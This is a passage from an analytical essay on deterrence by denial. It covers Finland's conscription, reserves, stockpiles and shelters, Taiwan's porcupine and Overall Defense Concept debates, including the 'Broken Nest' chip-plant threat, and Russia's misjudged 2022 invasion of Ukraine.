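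The case is weaker after 1944. Stalin needed the Red Army for the advance on Germany, and he got much of what he wanted from Finland without occupying it, including a naval base at Porkkala, near Helsinki, which the Soviet Union kept until 1956. An invasion might also have pushed neutral Sweden towards the West. The 1947 peace treaty limited the Finnish army to 34,400 men in peacetime, so it is unlikely to have looked very threatening. Finnish resistance probably did a lot to prevent an occupation during the war, while reassurance and Soviet priorities elsewhere explain more of the peace that followed. The memory of the Winter War may have strengthened both, but it is hard to show how much it influenced later Soviet decisions.

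### The present system

Most European countries cut their armies and civil defence after the Cold War, but Finland kept both. *Finnish Defense "Left of Bang"* (Raitasalo, 2023) attributes this to Russia's military capability, which remained threatening even if its intentions towards Finland might have changed in the 1990s. Raitasalo, a colonel who teaches at the Finnish National Defence University, adds that a country can get rid of military capabilities in a few years but needs decades to rebuild them.

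Finland also broadened total defence into what it calls comprehensive security, which covers non-military threats such as epidemics, cyberattacks and power cuts. The government's strategy names seven vital functions that must continue in all circumstances:

- leadership
- international and EU activities
- defence capability
- internal security
- the economy, infrastructure and security of supply
- the functional capacity of the population and services
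- psychological resilience

The military part follows a saying that Raitasalo quotes, that "even the biggest bear will not eat a porcupine". Finland aims to make any attack too damaging to the attacker to be attractive, rather than to match Russian forces. If a porcupine defence means many small, mobile weapons in place of a few large ones, Finland's forces only partly fit the description. By Szymański's count, they had 200 Leopard tanks, 62 fighter jets and about 800 pieces of artillery in 2020.

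#### Conscripts and reservists

Military service is compulsory for men and has been open to female volunteers since 1995. It lasts 165, 255 or 347 days, depending on the role. Van Vark puts the annual intake at about 22,000 conscripts, and Raitasalo says more than 70% of men serve. The Finnish Defence Forces' *Contingent 2/26 to start service in a new era* (2026) announced about 12,500 recruits for the July 2026 intake alone.

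After their service, conscripts join the reserve. Finland has a wartime strength of 280,000 and a reserve of about 900,000, according to an AFP report on SpaceWar. The wartime strength is the number of troops the Defence Forces plan to mobilise for a war, while the reserve is everyone with an obligation to serve who is still young enough to be called up. Van Vark notes that the Defence Forces can draw on the reserve to enlarge the wartime army. Forces News puts the reserve slightly lower, at about 870,000.

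Finland's reserve is growing because the country raised the age limit for reservists to 65 on 1 January 2026, from 50 for the rank and file and 60 for officers and non-commissioned officers. The Parliament of Finland's *Government proposes raising the age limit for reservists* stated that the change was expected to add 125,000 reservists over five years, bringing the total to about a million by 2031. The added reservists are all in their fifties and sixties, so they are more likely to fill specialist or support jobs than to strengthen the infantry. Only reservists with an assigned wartime task have to attend refresher training.

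Professional soldiers make up just under 3% of Finland's wartime force of 280,000, so the country can fight a large war only if its reservists report for duty and remember their training. Around 2020, Finland trained about 18,000 reservists a year in refresher exercises. At that rate, each reservist in the wartime force would train roughly once every fifteen years, although the government has since funded more exercises.

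Mobilisation also takes time, which Szymański considers a weakness in a sudden attack. Wartime Switzerland had the same difficulty. Finland has tried to reduce this weakness by assigning some conscripts to units it can fill quickly. Since 2016 the president has also been able to call up as many as 25,000 reservists without the usual three months' notice.

Other Finns train voluntarily. The National Defence Training Association, a non-governmental organisation, has about 2,000 volunteer instructors and teaches some 50,000 people a year, according to Szymański. Its courses include first aid, firefighting, shooting and radio use. The Defence Forces also run National Defence Courses for people in leading positions, such as members of parliament, company directors and editors. The National Defence Courses last three and a half weeks, and participants get to know the people they would have to work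 with in a crisis.

#### Stockpiles and firms

About 80% of Finland's imports arrive by sea, mostly through the Baltic, which an enemy could close. The National Emergency Supply Agency therefore keeps reserves of fuel, grain and other necessities. Szymański reports that, as of 2020, Finland required fuel stocks for about five months of normal consumption. European Union rules require stocks equal to 90 days of imports or 61 days of consumption. Finnish power stations also stored enough peat for six months.

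Private firms hold part of these reserves. Fuel importers must keep emergency stocks. Public health services must hold six months' worth of antibiotics, and pharmaceutical companies ten months' worth. Experts estimated that Finland would take six to twelve months to start producing antibiotics from scratch, so the stocks might just last until a new factory opened.

Some firms also have to write their own crisis plans. Industry took some of the initiative itself when its central committee set up a board for civil protection in businesses in 1959. The board trained managers to keep their companies safe and later widened its courses to cover ordinary peacetime security. Paasonen and Widlund trace the idea of comprehensive security partly to these courses.

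The authorities and firms also test their plans. In a 2014 exercise, they cut the electricity in Rovaniemi, a city of over 60,000 people in the far north, and restored it with nearby hydropower. The exercise assumed that the national grid had failed and that Finland could not import electricity from Sweden. It gave the operators practical evidence that a city could recover without outside help.

#### How many people can shelter?

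Finland requires a shelter in every building larger than 1,200 square metres, and the developer pays for it. Swiss law applies a similar requirement to ordinary new homes. In peacetime many Finnish shelters serve as car parks, sports halls or metro stations, and their owners must be able to clear them for use within 72 hours.

Reports disagree about how many people Finland's shelters can hold. Szymański counted about 45,000 shelters in 2020, with room for 3.6 million people, or 65% of the population. A 2023 Ministry of the Interior survey found about 50,500 shelters with 4.8 million places, enough for about 86% of the population. Murray's Euronews report, *Finland adopts an all-society model to build national defence*, says the country has more than 50,000 shelters, which can accommodate everyone.

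New building explains some of the increase since Szymański's report, but probably not all 1.2 million extra places in a few years. The later survey seems to have counted existing shelters more fully. Even so, "everyone" looks like an exaggeration, because the places are unevenly distributed. Murray reports 900,000 of them in Helsinki for about 700,000 residents. The surplus is useful for commuters and visitors, but not for people who live several hundred kilometres away. Many rural Finns live in houses far too small for the shelter rule to apply, so they would have to rely on cellars or evacuation.

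#### The law behind the system

Finnish statutes hardly use the term "comprehensive security". The government defined it in a December 2012 decision and did not intend it to give anyone new powers. Officials removed the term from a draft law on the Government Situation Centre after several people objected during consultation. Paasonen and Widlund argue that the system's legal force comes from ordinary laws that assign tasks and duties.

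The oldest of these laws, on civil protection and emergency stockpiles, date from 1958. The constitution obliges every citizen to take part in national defence, and the official Suomi.fi guide *Military conflicts and civil defence* tells civilians that in wartime they would have to do work suited to their abilities. Section 12 of the Emergency Powers Act of 2011 requires ministries, state agencies and municipalities to prepare to keep doing their jobs in an emergency.

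The same act lists the emergencies that can justify special powers, including an armed attack, a serious threat of one, a major disaster and a very widespread dangerous disease. According to Raitasalo, the government can then control production, wages and transport, requisition buildings and vehicles, and direct people into compulsory work. A separate law lets the president declare a state of defence by decree, but the decree goes to Parliament immediately and lapses if Parliament rejects it.

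A Security Committee of senior officials helps ministries coordinate their preparations. In a crisis, the competent authority leads and other authorities support it, while the committee has no power to command anyone. Finland is still revising the laws governing this system, partly to deal with attacks that fall short of open war. Paasonen and Widlund point out that ministries draft most legislation separately, which makes large reforms difficult, and that a parliamentary committee has criticised the fragmented management of cybersecurity.

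### Would Finns fight?

A reserve army deters only if an enemy believes that the reservists will turn up. Finland therefore measures the "will to defend the country" (*maanpuolustustahto*) every year. An advisory board under the Ministry of Defence runs the main survey, which asks whether Finns should defend themselves with arms against an attack in all situations, even if the outcome is uncertain. ABC Color's *Solo uno de cada tres finlandeses cree que EE. UU. defendería a* (2026) reports that 80% agreed in the results published in December 2026. In the same survey, 79% said they would take part in national defence themselves.

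The wording matters when comparing surveys. In 2015 Gallup International asked people in 64 countries whether they would be willing to fight for their own country, which is a more personal question than whether Finns in general should resist. Among Finns, 74% said yes, compared with 61% worldwide and 25% in Western Europe.

In November 2025, the research group E2 asked more than 2,000 people aged 18 to 30 a milder version of the question. Four in five said they were ready to defend Finland "either armed or unarmed", according to Demokraatti's *Kysely* (2026). That includes people who would serve only in unarmed roles, such as driving an ambulance. Three in four respondents opposed war and violence on principle, including many who were willing to take up arms if Finland needed them.

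These figures have been very high for years. However, the Ministry of Defence and the Defence Forces commissioned some of the research, and people answering a survey in peacetime cannot know how they would behave under fire. Deterrence depends as much on how the enemy reads the surveys as on whether they are accurate. Russian planners can at least easily find a publicly reported 80%, and it is consistent with Finland's resistance to the Soviet invasion in 1939.

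### Joining an alliance

Finland applied to join NATO after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and became a member on 4 April 2023. It gave up military non-alignment, and with it what remained of the old policy of reassuring Moscow, in exchange for the protection of Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which allies treat an attack on one member as an attack on all.

Before it joined NATO in 2023, Finland relied almost entirely on denial. An attacker now also has to consider possible punishment by Finland's allies, some of which have nuclear weapons. Allied troops and aircraft could also help with denial by fighting alongside the Finns.

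The formula shows why a country in an alliance still needs a strong national defence. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of winning a prize worth 100, so pB is 90 throughout. Suppose also that allied retaliation has a 30% chance of happening and would inflict a loss of 200 on the attacker, so the expected punishment is 60. These numbers are again only illustrative, and they ignore any allied help in the fighting itself.

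| Situation | C | qP | Value of attacking | V | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What Moscow expected in 1939 | 10 | 0 | 80 | 10 | Yes |
| Strong defence with reassurance | 60 | 0 | 30 | 35 | No |
| Alliance with weak defence | 10 | 60 | 20 | 10 | Yes |
| Alliance with strong defence | 60 | 60 | −30 | 10 | No |
| Strong defence, allies half as likely to retaliate | 60 | 30 | 0 | 10 | No |

V falls back to 10 in the last three rows because Russia objects to NATO's enlargement and so gains less from the status quo. The alliance has to make up for this loss. In the example, neither the alliance nor the strong defence would be enough by itself, but together they leave enough margin to allow for some doubt about the allies.

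ABC Color reports that 45% of Finns in the 2026 survey thought the United States would not defend Europe if it were attacked, up from 35% a year earlier. Yet 85% still supported NATO membership, and 89% said defence cooperation with the other Nordic countries strengthened Finland's security. Finnish politicians have been careful to maintain the national defence. Antti Häkkänen, the defence minister, told Euronews that the ability to act alone in all circumstances was the country's most important tool.

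Membership also gives Finland obligations to others. Nordic Defence Sector's *Finnish bill would let reservists train in Sweden and Norway without consent* (2026) describes a government bill of November 2026 that would allow the Defence Forces to send reservists to exercises in Sweden, Norway and on the Baltic Sea without each reservist's consent. If Parliament approves the bill, it will take effect in July 2027. Preparing to help defend other countries is a considerable change for an army that had trained mainly to defend Finland's own territory.

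### What the system costs

The largest burden is probably the time conscription takes from young people. If 22,000 conscripts a year serve between 165 and 347 days each, their combined service is somewhere between 10,000 and 21,000 years. Most conscripts would otherwise be studying or working, and almost all are men. In the E2 survey, 54% of young adults thought men-only conscription was contrary to equality.

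The obligation continues after service. *Finland Widens Civilian Call-Ups* (Teige, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Parliament approved up to 40 days of refresher training for people who had chosen civilian service for reasons of conscience.

The stockpiles cost much less than the military. A levy of about 0.5% on the retail price of fuel and electricity brought in roughly €50 million a year around 2020, or about €9 per resident. Shelters make buildings more expensive, and owners have to inspect and maintain them. Defence spending was about €3 billion a year at the time of Szymański's report, and Finland planned to spend more than €10 billion on new fighter jets and warships. Among the young adults in the E2 survey, about half opposed a larger defence budget if it meant cuts to other public services, and a little over a third supported it.

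Total defence also gives the armed forces a large place in civilian life. Van Vark cites critics who thought the Cold War model militarised the nation, and finds that the military still has a relatively strong influence on the broader system that replaced it. For example, the permanent secretary of the Ministry of Defence heads the Security Committee. She also cites researchers who complain of scarce resources and rivalry between agencies, and who say that local communities have gained little real power despite the talk of involving them.

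Most of the system would work badly without a high level of trust. Reservists have to believe that their neighbours will also report for duty, and companies have to share information about their weaknesses with officials. Citizens have to accept that the government could direct their work and requisition their property in an emergency. Raitasalo credits the welfare state and good schools with keeping Finnish society united, and claims that Russian information campaigns have had practically no effect there. He is a little too confident about this, since Szymański found that the arrival of 32,500 asylum seekers during the 2015–2016 migration crisis polarised the Finns and strengthened the extreme right.

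Finns trust the Defence Forces and the police much more than the government, which would have to use the emergency powers. In an OECD survey of about 2,000 people in October 2025, nine in ten trusted the Defence Forces and the police, while slightly fewer than half trusted the government, Demokraatti reported.

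## Taiwan's porcupine strategy

Taiwan is an island democracy of 23 million people. China claims it as its territory and has threatened to take it by force. An invading army would have to cross the Taiwan Strait, about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, by sea or air, which gives Taiwan an advantage that Finland did not have. But China's forces are far larger. The Diplomat's *Taiwan's Overall Defense Concept, Explained* (2020) put China's military spending at more than twenty times Taiwan's and its active troops at twelve times as many. In 2018 War on the Rocks reported that China had 1,490 fighter aircraft to Taiwan's 420, and 240 warships to Taiwan's 23.

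A porcupine strategy relies on many small, mobile weapons that are hard to destroy, instead of a few large armed ships, aircraft and vehicles. *Defending Taiwan* (Ford, 2022) describes the aim as making an invasion "too costly to contemplate". Taiwan has debated the strategy for almost twenty years and has only partly adopted it.

### Surviving the first strike

In the early 2000s, President Chen Shui-bian's government wanted to use ships and aircraft to defeat an invasion far from the coast. Dotson notes in *Taiwan's Defense Policies in Evolution* that the policy also encouraged longer-range missiles. People unofficially discussed using them against Chinese bases or even the Three Gorges Dam, which would have been deterrence by punishment against a nuclear power.

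William Murray, a professor at the US Naval War College, argued nearly the opposite in 2008. He thought neither Taiwan's navy nor its air force was likely to survive a long bombardment by precise missiles. Ports and runways cannot move, so China could destroy many ships and jets before they fired. Such expensive weapons may even encourage an attacker to strike early, because a single surprise attack can destroy so much of the defence.

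Murray wanted Taiwan to absorb the bombardment instead of trying to shoot down every missile. It would harden key facilities, build spares for critical infrastructure and stockpile supplies for a blockade. A professional army with mobile, short-range weapons would then fight the landing. He considered weapons aimed at targets like the dam destabilising and wanted Taiwan to give them up.

The next president, Ma Ying-jeou, took up the idea under the name "Hard ROC", after Taiwan's official name, the Republic of China. His government used it partly to justify a smaller military. It planned to cut nearly 100,000 personnel and shortened conscription to four months, which many Taiwanese mocked as a summer camp. Murray had asked for a professional army, but volunteers were expensive and hard to recruit.

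### The Overall Defense Concept

Admiral Lee Hsi-min, Taiwan's chief of the general staff from 2017 to 2019, developed similar ideas into the Overall Defense Concept. He redefined victory so that Taiwan wins if China fails to invade the island and take political control of it, even if Taiwan does not defeat the Chinese military as a whole. Preventing that takeover is still difficult, but a much smaller force might manage it.

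In The Diplomat, the admiral and the researcher Eric Lee wrote that Taiwan should keep a few high-quality conventional platforms, mainly for peacetime patrols, and buy "a large number of small things" for a war. The admiral's plan for the fighting is to protect the force, win the decisive battle near the coast, and destroy the invader at the landing beach.

| Stage of invasion | What China has to do | How Taiwan would respond |
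|---|---|---|
| Bombardment | Destroy airfields, ports, radars and command posts | Hide and scatter its forces, set up decoys, repair runways |
| Crossing | Carry troops and heavy equipment over the strait | Find the ships with drones and mobile radars, and fire missiles at them from trucks |
| Approach | Get through to the beaches | Lay sea mines and obstacles, and attack with small missile boats |
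| Landing | Unload troops and vehicles under fire | Use drones, precision weapons and ground troops |
| Fighting inland | Take ports, roads and the capital | Fight in the cities and mountains with soldiers and reservists |

During the bombardment, Taiwan would mainly try to keep some of its forces intact. Missile boats would hide among the fishing boats in more than 200 fishing ports, while ground troops would move into cities, jungle and mountains. China can find a frigate in harbour fairly easily, but it would have to locate each missile truck separately and tell it apart from the decoys.

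Once the invasion fleet sails, aerial drones and mobile radars would locate the ships, and the surviving truck-mounted launchers would fire anti-ship missiles from the shore and drive away. Any warships and fighters that survived the bombardment would join the attack.

Lee thinks the fleet is most vulnerable as it nears the beaches. A minefield can help even if it sinks few ships, because the rest must wait or pass through narrow cleared lanes, where they are easier targets for missiles and fast boats. Lee also suggests using fish-farming equipment as beach obstacles and building wind farms off the most exposed beaches.

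If Chinese troops get ashore, reservists form the last line of defence. They would fight with shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles and mobile rocket launchers, in small units that can act without orders from headquarters. Engineers would try to slow the advance. Focus Taiwan's *2026 Han Kuang highlights* (2026), on Taiwan's main annual military exercise, describes a planned drill to block the new Danjiang Bridge, which offers a fast route from the coast to Taipei.

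Each of these weapons has to stop only part of the invasion force. Suppose 100 transport ships set out. Missiles stop 30% of them during the crossing, mines and boats stop 30% of the rest near the coast, and drones and artillery stop 30% of those that reach the beach. Only 34 ships then unload. The number rises to 61 if each layer stops just 15%. The calculation treats the layers as independent, but they all need sensors and communications, so a bombardment that destroyed these would weaken every layer at once.

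In January 2024 a reporter from The Washington Times (2024) visited Red Beach, a likely landing site, and found a man fishing beside his car. The man said the plan was to defend further inland. An empty beach in peacetime is weak evidence against the strategy, because mobile launchers are supposed to stay out of sight. But Taiwan still has to convince China that hundreds of hidden missiles exist and work, a problem common to concealed defences.

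### The dispute over large platforms

President Tsai Ing-wen endorsed Lee's concept in 2019 and called it a priority in 2020. But Dotson, a former US Navy officer, reports that it quickly lost momentum after Lee retired, because it conflicted with the military's habits, interests and view of the threat. The official strategy of 2021 again planned to fight China everywhere, starting on "the opposite shore". Dotson criticises this strategy for setting no clear priorities.

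The concept's wording outlasted its priorities. The Taipei Times (2021) reported that General Chen Pao-yu, a later chief of staff, restated Lee's three-part plan in July 2021. Lee also kept campaigning, telling an American audience in *Taiwan's Overall Defense Concept* (Lee, 2021) that Taiwan would fail if it continued to use traditional methods. His 2022 book, reviewed in War on the Rocks' *Taiwan's Theory of the Fight* (2024), called for a "paradigm shift" away from expensive platforms.

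#### For small weapons

Cost is a strong argument for small weapons. Taiwan cannot match China ship for ship, and each large purchase concentrates a lot of value in one vulnerable target. The prototype of Taiwan's new submarine cost about NT$49.3 billion (US$1.6 billion), according to its manufacturer. That is more than three-quarters of the NT$63.4 billion for drones in Taiwan's 2026 budget. Large platforms also need decades of maintenance and foreign spare parts.

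#### For ships and jets

Supporters of larger platforms answer that Taiwan's daily problem is "grey-zone" pressure, meaning hostile acts short of war, rather than invasion. China sends warplanes and warships near the island almost daily. Its speedboats have rammed Taiwanese coast guard vessels, and its dredgers take sand illegally from nearby waters. Taiwan's defence ministry fears that such pressure could let China win "without a fight" by gradually changing what everyone accepts as normal.

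A missile truck is of little use against intrusions, because it can only fire at the intruding ship, which might start a war, or do nothing. A patrol ship can follow the intruder and show that Taiwan still controls the area. Large platforms are also visible to the public, whose confidence matters if China hopes to make the Taiwanese give up. Dotson thinks the dispute mostly comes down to which threat one considers more serious, since mobile weapons are better against an invasion and conventional forces are better against intrusions.

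Lee accepts much of this. His own concept keeps some fighters and ships for patrols and morale, so the argument is mainly about proportions. Grey-zone pressure is a good reason to have coast guard ships and some fighters, but a poor reason to have 108 American Abrams tanks, because tanks cannot patrol the sea. Lee still counted the tanks as part of the small conventional force he thought Taiwan needed.

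Cheap drones may take over some of the patrol work. An executive of Maritime Tactical Systems, an American company selling 25 sea drones to Taiwan's coast guard, told AFP that small uncrewed boats relieve the coast guard and navy of some missions, though he has a commercial interest in saying so. Even when a drone is watching a dredger, the coast guard still has to send officers to arrest the crew.

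The two sides have come closer since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Ryan's *The Overall Defence Concept* describes renewed interest in Lee's ideas after the invasion, and the defence ministry's 2023 report emphasised mobility, concealment and decentralised command more than before. The report also proposed striking Chinese forces while they were still assembling, which goes beyond anything Murray recommended. Taiwan's Tuo Chiang-class ships are something of a compromise, since they weigh only 685 tons but can patrol in peacetime and carry anti-ship missiles for a war.

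#### Blockade

China could also try to force Taiwan to surrender by cutting off its shipping. Beach defences would not stop this, because no troops would be landing. Taiwan imports almost all its fuel, so a long blockade could shut down its power stations and factories.

Supporters of a larger navy want ships that could escort merchant vessels through a blockade. Murray preferred stockpiles and infrastructure that would let Taiwan hold out alone. The better choice depends on how much force China would use. Escorts could help if China only stopped and inspected ships, because China would have to decide whether to fire first. If China was willing to sink the escorts, they would be vulnerable to the missiles that worried Murray. Stockpiles would help in both cases until they ran out.

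The formula from the first section shows why a strong coastal defence may not be enough. Suppose success is worth 100 to China and leaving Taiwan alone is worth 10. With few defences, an invasion has a 60% chance of success and costs 20, while a blockade has a 40% chance and costs 10. Coastal defences cut the invasion's chance of success to 25% and raise its cost to 40. Stockpiles cut the blockade's chance of success to 15%.

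| Taiwan's preparations | Value of invading | Value of blockading |
|---|---|---|
| Few | 60 − 20 = 40 | 40 − 10 = 30 |
| Coastal defence | 25 − 40 = −15 | 40 − 10 = 30 |
| Coastal defence and stockpiles | 25 − 40 = −15 | 15 − 10 = 5 |

In the second row, China no longer wants to invade, but it still does better by blockading Taiwan than by leaving it alone. Only the combination in the last row deters both an invasion and a blockade.

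### What war games suggest

In January 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published the results of the best-known public war game on an invasion of Taiwan. It ran a Chinese invasion in 2026 twenty-four times under different assumptions. In most runs the United States, Japan and Taiwan defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. China usually sank Taiwan's large warships, which fits Murray's prediction.

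These results depend heavily on the assumptions that Taiwan keeps fighting and that the United States joins quickly and uses its bases in Japan. China won when Taiwan fought alone. The game therefore gives little support to the idea that a porcupine defence could defeat an invasion by itself, although it might delay one long enough for help to arrive. War games also depend on estimates of how weapons never used in such a war would perform, so the pattern across runs is more informative than any one result.

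Taiwan's own Han Kuang exercises include a tabletop war game, but in the public part in August, troops mainly rehearse the defence. This makes the exercises better evidence of what the troops have practised than of who would win.

### Destroying the chip plants

A porcupine defence makes Taiwan harder to capture, while *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) proposes reducing what China would gain from an invasion. Taiwan would threaten to destroy the plants of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) if China invades. TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced computer chips, and China buys many chips from Taiwan. According to Global Taiwan Institute's *TSMC*, the plan also includes attacks on chip plants in mainland China and the prospect of a long insurgency.

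The title comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg stays whole under a broken nest. Hot Air's *Army War College suggests 'Broken Nest' strategy for deterring a Chinese invasion* (2022) explains that the threat appeals to Washington because it could work without any American promise to fight, so it might deter China without risking a war between great powers.

McKinney and Harris call this deterrence by punishment, because China would end up worse off than before the war. Part of it is closer to denial, since China cannot gain from factories that no longer exist. The two effects can differ greatly in size. In the earlier example, the invasion was worth 60 − 20 = 40 to China. If the plants make up 20 of the 100 that Taiwan is worth, destroying them lowers the value of the attack to 48 − 20 = 28, which is still above 10. If losing the chips also does 30 of damage to China's economy, the value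 falls to −2 and the attack is no longer worthwhile. The threat's effectiveness therefore depends more on how badly China needs the chips than on whether it wants to own the factories.

#### Would Taiwan do it?

The Swiss made a similar threat about their railway tunnels, but Taiwan would be destroying a much larger part of its own economy. If the government destroyed the plants at the start of an invasion, it would lose them even if it won the war. If it waited, Chinese troops might capture them first. After a defeat, the Taiwanese would also have good reason to save the plants, because they would need the jobs. An automatic trigger would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then wreck the industry in peacetime.

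The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* adds that the plan could hurt Taiwan more than China. McKinney and Harris argue that Taiwan would look unwilling to take risks if it refused even to consider harming its own economy. The article replies that a signal isn't effective just because it hurts the sender. It also points out that Taiwan's missiles need chips, though this matters less if Taiwan builds the missiles before a war.

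The National Interest suggests that a chip embargo might have much the same effect. It would be reversible and would leave the factories standing, but it would require cooperation from the United States and other countries, which might lift it once the war was over.

#### Do chips matter to Beijing?

China has claimed Taiwan since 1949, almost four decades before TSMC was founded. In December 2021 China's Taiwan Affairs Office published a response to McKinney and Harris saying that unification was "definitely not for TSMC". Beijing would say this anyway to discourage the threat, but the history supports it. An opinion piece from the Gatestone Institute claims that Xi Jinping would take the island even if it were a radioactive slab. That is an exaggeration, but nationalism and security probably matter far more to him than the factories.

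The argument about China's need for chips is stronger, at least for now. In 2020 China made only 6% of the semiconductors it used. But a war might stop Taiwan's plants anyway, because they depend on foreign chemicals, parts and software. If so, China must already expect to lose their chips, and a threat to blow up the plants adds little. The deterrent effect will also shrink as China builds its own chip industry. Threatening to destroy the plants is therefore a doubtful substitute for defending the island, and it could leave Taiwan much poorer if the threat failed to deter an invasion.

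### Budgets, reservists and civil defence in late 2026

In November 2025 President Lai Ching-te announced a special defence budget of NT$1.25 trillion (about US$40 billion) for 2026 to 2033. The two main opposition parties, the Kuomintang and the Taiwan People's Party, control the legislature and passed a smaller NT$780 billion version in May 2026. According to ABC Color's *El Parlamento de Taiwán aprueba aumentar el gasto militar* (2026), NT$300 billion of this was for American weapons that Washington had already announced and NT$480 billion for a possible later round.

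The opposition left weapons made in Taiwan, including 200,000 drones, out of the special budget. *Cabinet mulls new special bill* (Chung and Chin, 2026) reports that Kuomintang legislators defended the cuts as fiscal discipline and said the government could put the missing items in other budgets. But the law tied the special budget to American deliveries, which Taiwan does not control. América TeVé's *Taiwán inicia sus maniobras militares anuales* reported in August that a US$14 billion arms package had been waiting for American approval for months. After visiting China in May, Donald Trump had called arms sales to Taiwan a good bargaining chip.

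The legislature restored money for Taiwanese drones over the following months. In August it passed the 2026 budget, almost a year after the government had submitted it, and Focus Taiwan's *Legislature passes 2026 budget after record delay, drone budget intact* (2026) reports that legislators kept the NT$63.4 billion for drones. Later that month the legislature passed a separate drone law worth up to NT$240 billion over six years. On 20 November it approved a supplementary budget without cuts, including NT$145.7 billion for defence, according to 聯合新聞網's *追加預算三讀6,076億元一毛未刪*.

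ABC Color's *Taiwán planea destinar 4.600 millones de dólares adicionales a Defensa en 2026* (2026) lists what the government planned to buy with the supplementary money in 2027:

- more than 600 coastal surveillance drones
- more than 40,000 coastal attack drones
- more than 100 explosive sea drones

In total, the military wants over 200,000 attack drones and 1,320 sea drones, according to Hindustan Times' *Taiwan spends billions on sea and aerial drones to deter China*. These drones are much closer to Lee's "large number of small things" than the tanks and submarines were. The cabinet has also proposed a 2027 defence budget of NT$1.12 trillion, or 3.01% of GDP (Focus Taiwan, *Cabinet approves 2027 budget proposal, defense spending at 3.01% of GDP*, 2026). Lai's government has promised to raise that to 5% by 2030.

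Defence money can be held up even after it is approved. In October, more than 150 requests to release frozen defence funds were still waiting for legislators to review them, according to UA.News' *More than 150 requests to unfreeze defense funds remain unreviewed in Taiwan*. The army was waiting to buy spare parts for its Abrams tanks. The legislature had also frozen 10% of the money for communications systems that help scattered units fight without central orders. A porcupine defence particularly needs such systems, but opposition legislators had raised concerns about the purchasing conditions and possible duplication.

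#### Too few soldiers

Taiwan restored one-year conscription in 2024. Dotson found that only about 9,000 conscripts began training that year, because many young men defer their service to study. The regular forces are also short of people, with 215,000 positions but only about 169,000 volunteers in 2023. MGR Online's *ไต้หวันปฏิรูประบบทหารกองหนุนครั้งใหญ่*, a Thai report, puts staffing at about 79% and says the number of men eligible for service could fall below 80,000 in 2027, from nearly 98,000 in 2023.

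Drones can replace some soldiers, but a defence made of small weapons also needs many trained crews who must make their own decisions. Dotson describes Taiwan's command system as rigid and hierarchical. Taiwan tried to change this in the 2026 Han Kuang exercise by making junior officers explain to their commanders how they would carry out a mission.

Since 2026 all reservists have had to train for 14 days at each call-up, instead of five to seven. A reservist can be called up as many as four times in eight years, so 香港中通社's *台防務部門：後備軍人教召一律改14天* (2026) gives a maximum of 56 days. The new course covers drones and American rocket launchers. More than 5,000 reservists in two brigades took part in the August exercise, compared with about 3,000 the year before.

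Longer training does not solve all of the reserves' problems. Lu De-yun, a former defence ministry spokesman, complains in the MGR Online report that reservists still have no clear wartime role and seem to be responsible for everything from front-line combat to public order. Analysts quoted in *Too few troops, too much tech* (Chung, 2026) also doubt whether enough reservists would be willing to fight.

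#### Preparing civilians

Lai created a Whole-of-Society Defence Resilience Committee in 2024, with 27 representatives from government agencies and private organisations. It is supposed to coordinate logistics, medical care and other civilian help in a war or disaster. People familiar with its first meetings told Dotson that it had made only limited progress.

The government now runs city drills during Han Kuang. In August 2026 it planned to slow mobile internet for 30 minutes during air raid drills so people would experience disrupted communications, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan begins military drills as China pressure grows*. This was a much milder test than Finland's power cut in Rovaniemi.

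## Ukraine: strong resistance that did not prevent invasion

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 but failed to take Kyiv and withdrew from the area around it within six weeks. Ukraine had given up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s and could not threaten serious retaliation, so it depended on denial, as Finland did before it joined NATO. Ukraine's defence preserved the state but did not deter Russia from invading. Russia also captured a lot of land in the south and east, and by 2025 it held about a fifth of the country.

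### What Moscow expected

Russia planned to invade Ukraine over about ten days and then occupy it, according to Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues (2022), in *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London. The study draws partly on orders that retreating Russian troops left behind. The Guardian's *Russia's vicious tactics in Ukraine serve only to further expose its weakness* (2022) quotes the study's account of these orders. Under the plan, Russia's special services were mainly responsible for eliminating Ukraine's political leaders. Special forces and airborne troops would seize power stations, airfields, water supplies, the central bank and parliament. The invaders would avoid bombing power stations and railways because Russia needed them for the occupation.

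Russia's plan therefore aimed to take over a working state quickly, before its army could fight a long war. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) reports that in October 2021 Western intelligence officials concluded the Russians thought they could take Kyiv in 72 hours.

Russian airborne troops landed at Hostomel airport, just outside Kyiv, on the first morning of the invasion. Ukrainian forces counter-attacked and shelled the runway, so Russia could not fly in reinforcements as planned. Russia's armoured columns got stuck on the roads north of the city. By August 2023, American officials privately put Russian casualties at 300,000, including 120,000 dead.

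PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study Russia and its neighbours, attributes the invasion plan to a small group of Putin's advisers who wrongly assumed Ukraine would not resist. Much of their information came from the Federal Security Service (FSB). Ukrainian and Western officials quoted in Hot Air's *Russia's spies misread Ukraine and misled Kremlin as war loomed* (2022) were unsure whether FSB analysts had failed to foresee the resistance or had foreseen it and not told Putin.

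If Russian analysts failed to foresee Ukraine's strong resistance, Ukraine might have deterred the invasion by showing its strength more clearly. If they foresaw it but kept quiet, even frequent displays of strength might have made no difference. *The autocrat's intelligence paradox* (2023) argues that autocrats often have this problem because they keep large intelligence agencies close but struggle to use them for making decisions.

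Moscow also expected the West to give Ukraine little help. *Inside Vladimir Putin's Hall of Mirrors* attributes this to a belief that Western countries depended on Russia more than Russia depended on them, and would abandon Ukraine rather than expose their weakness. Russia's leaders therefore underestimated both the fighting and the foreign help that would prolong it.

### A defence that was hard to see

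Russia's political system does not fully explain the mistake, because people outside it made the same one. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War* finds that leading Western experts were very confident in judgements about both armies that proved wildly wrong. According to World Politics Review, senior European and American officials thought the Ukrainian state was more likely to collapse than to organise effective resistance.

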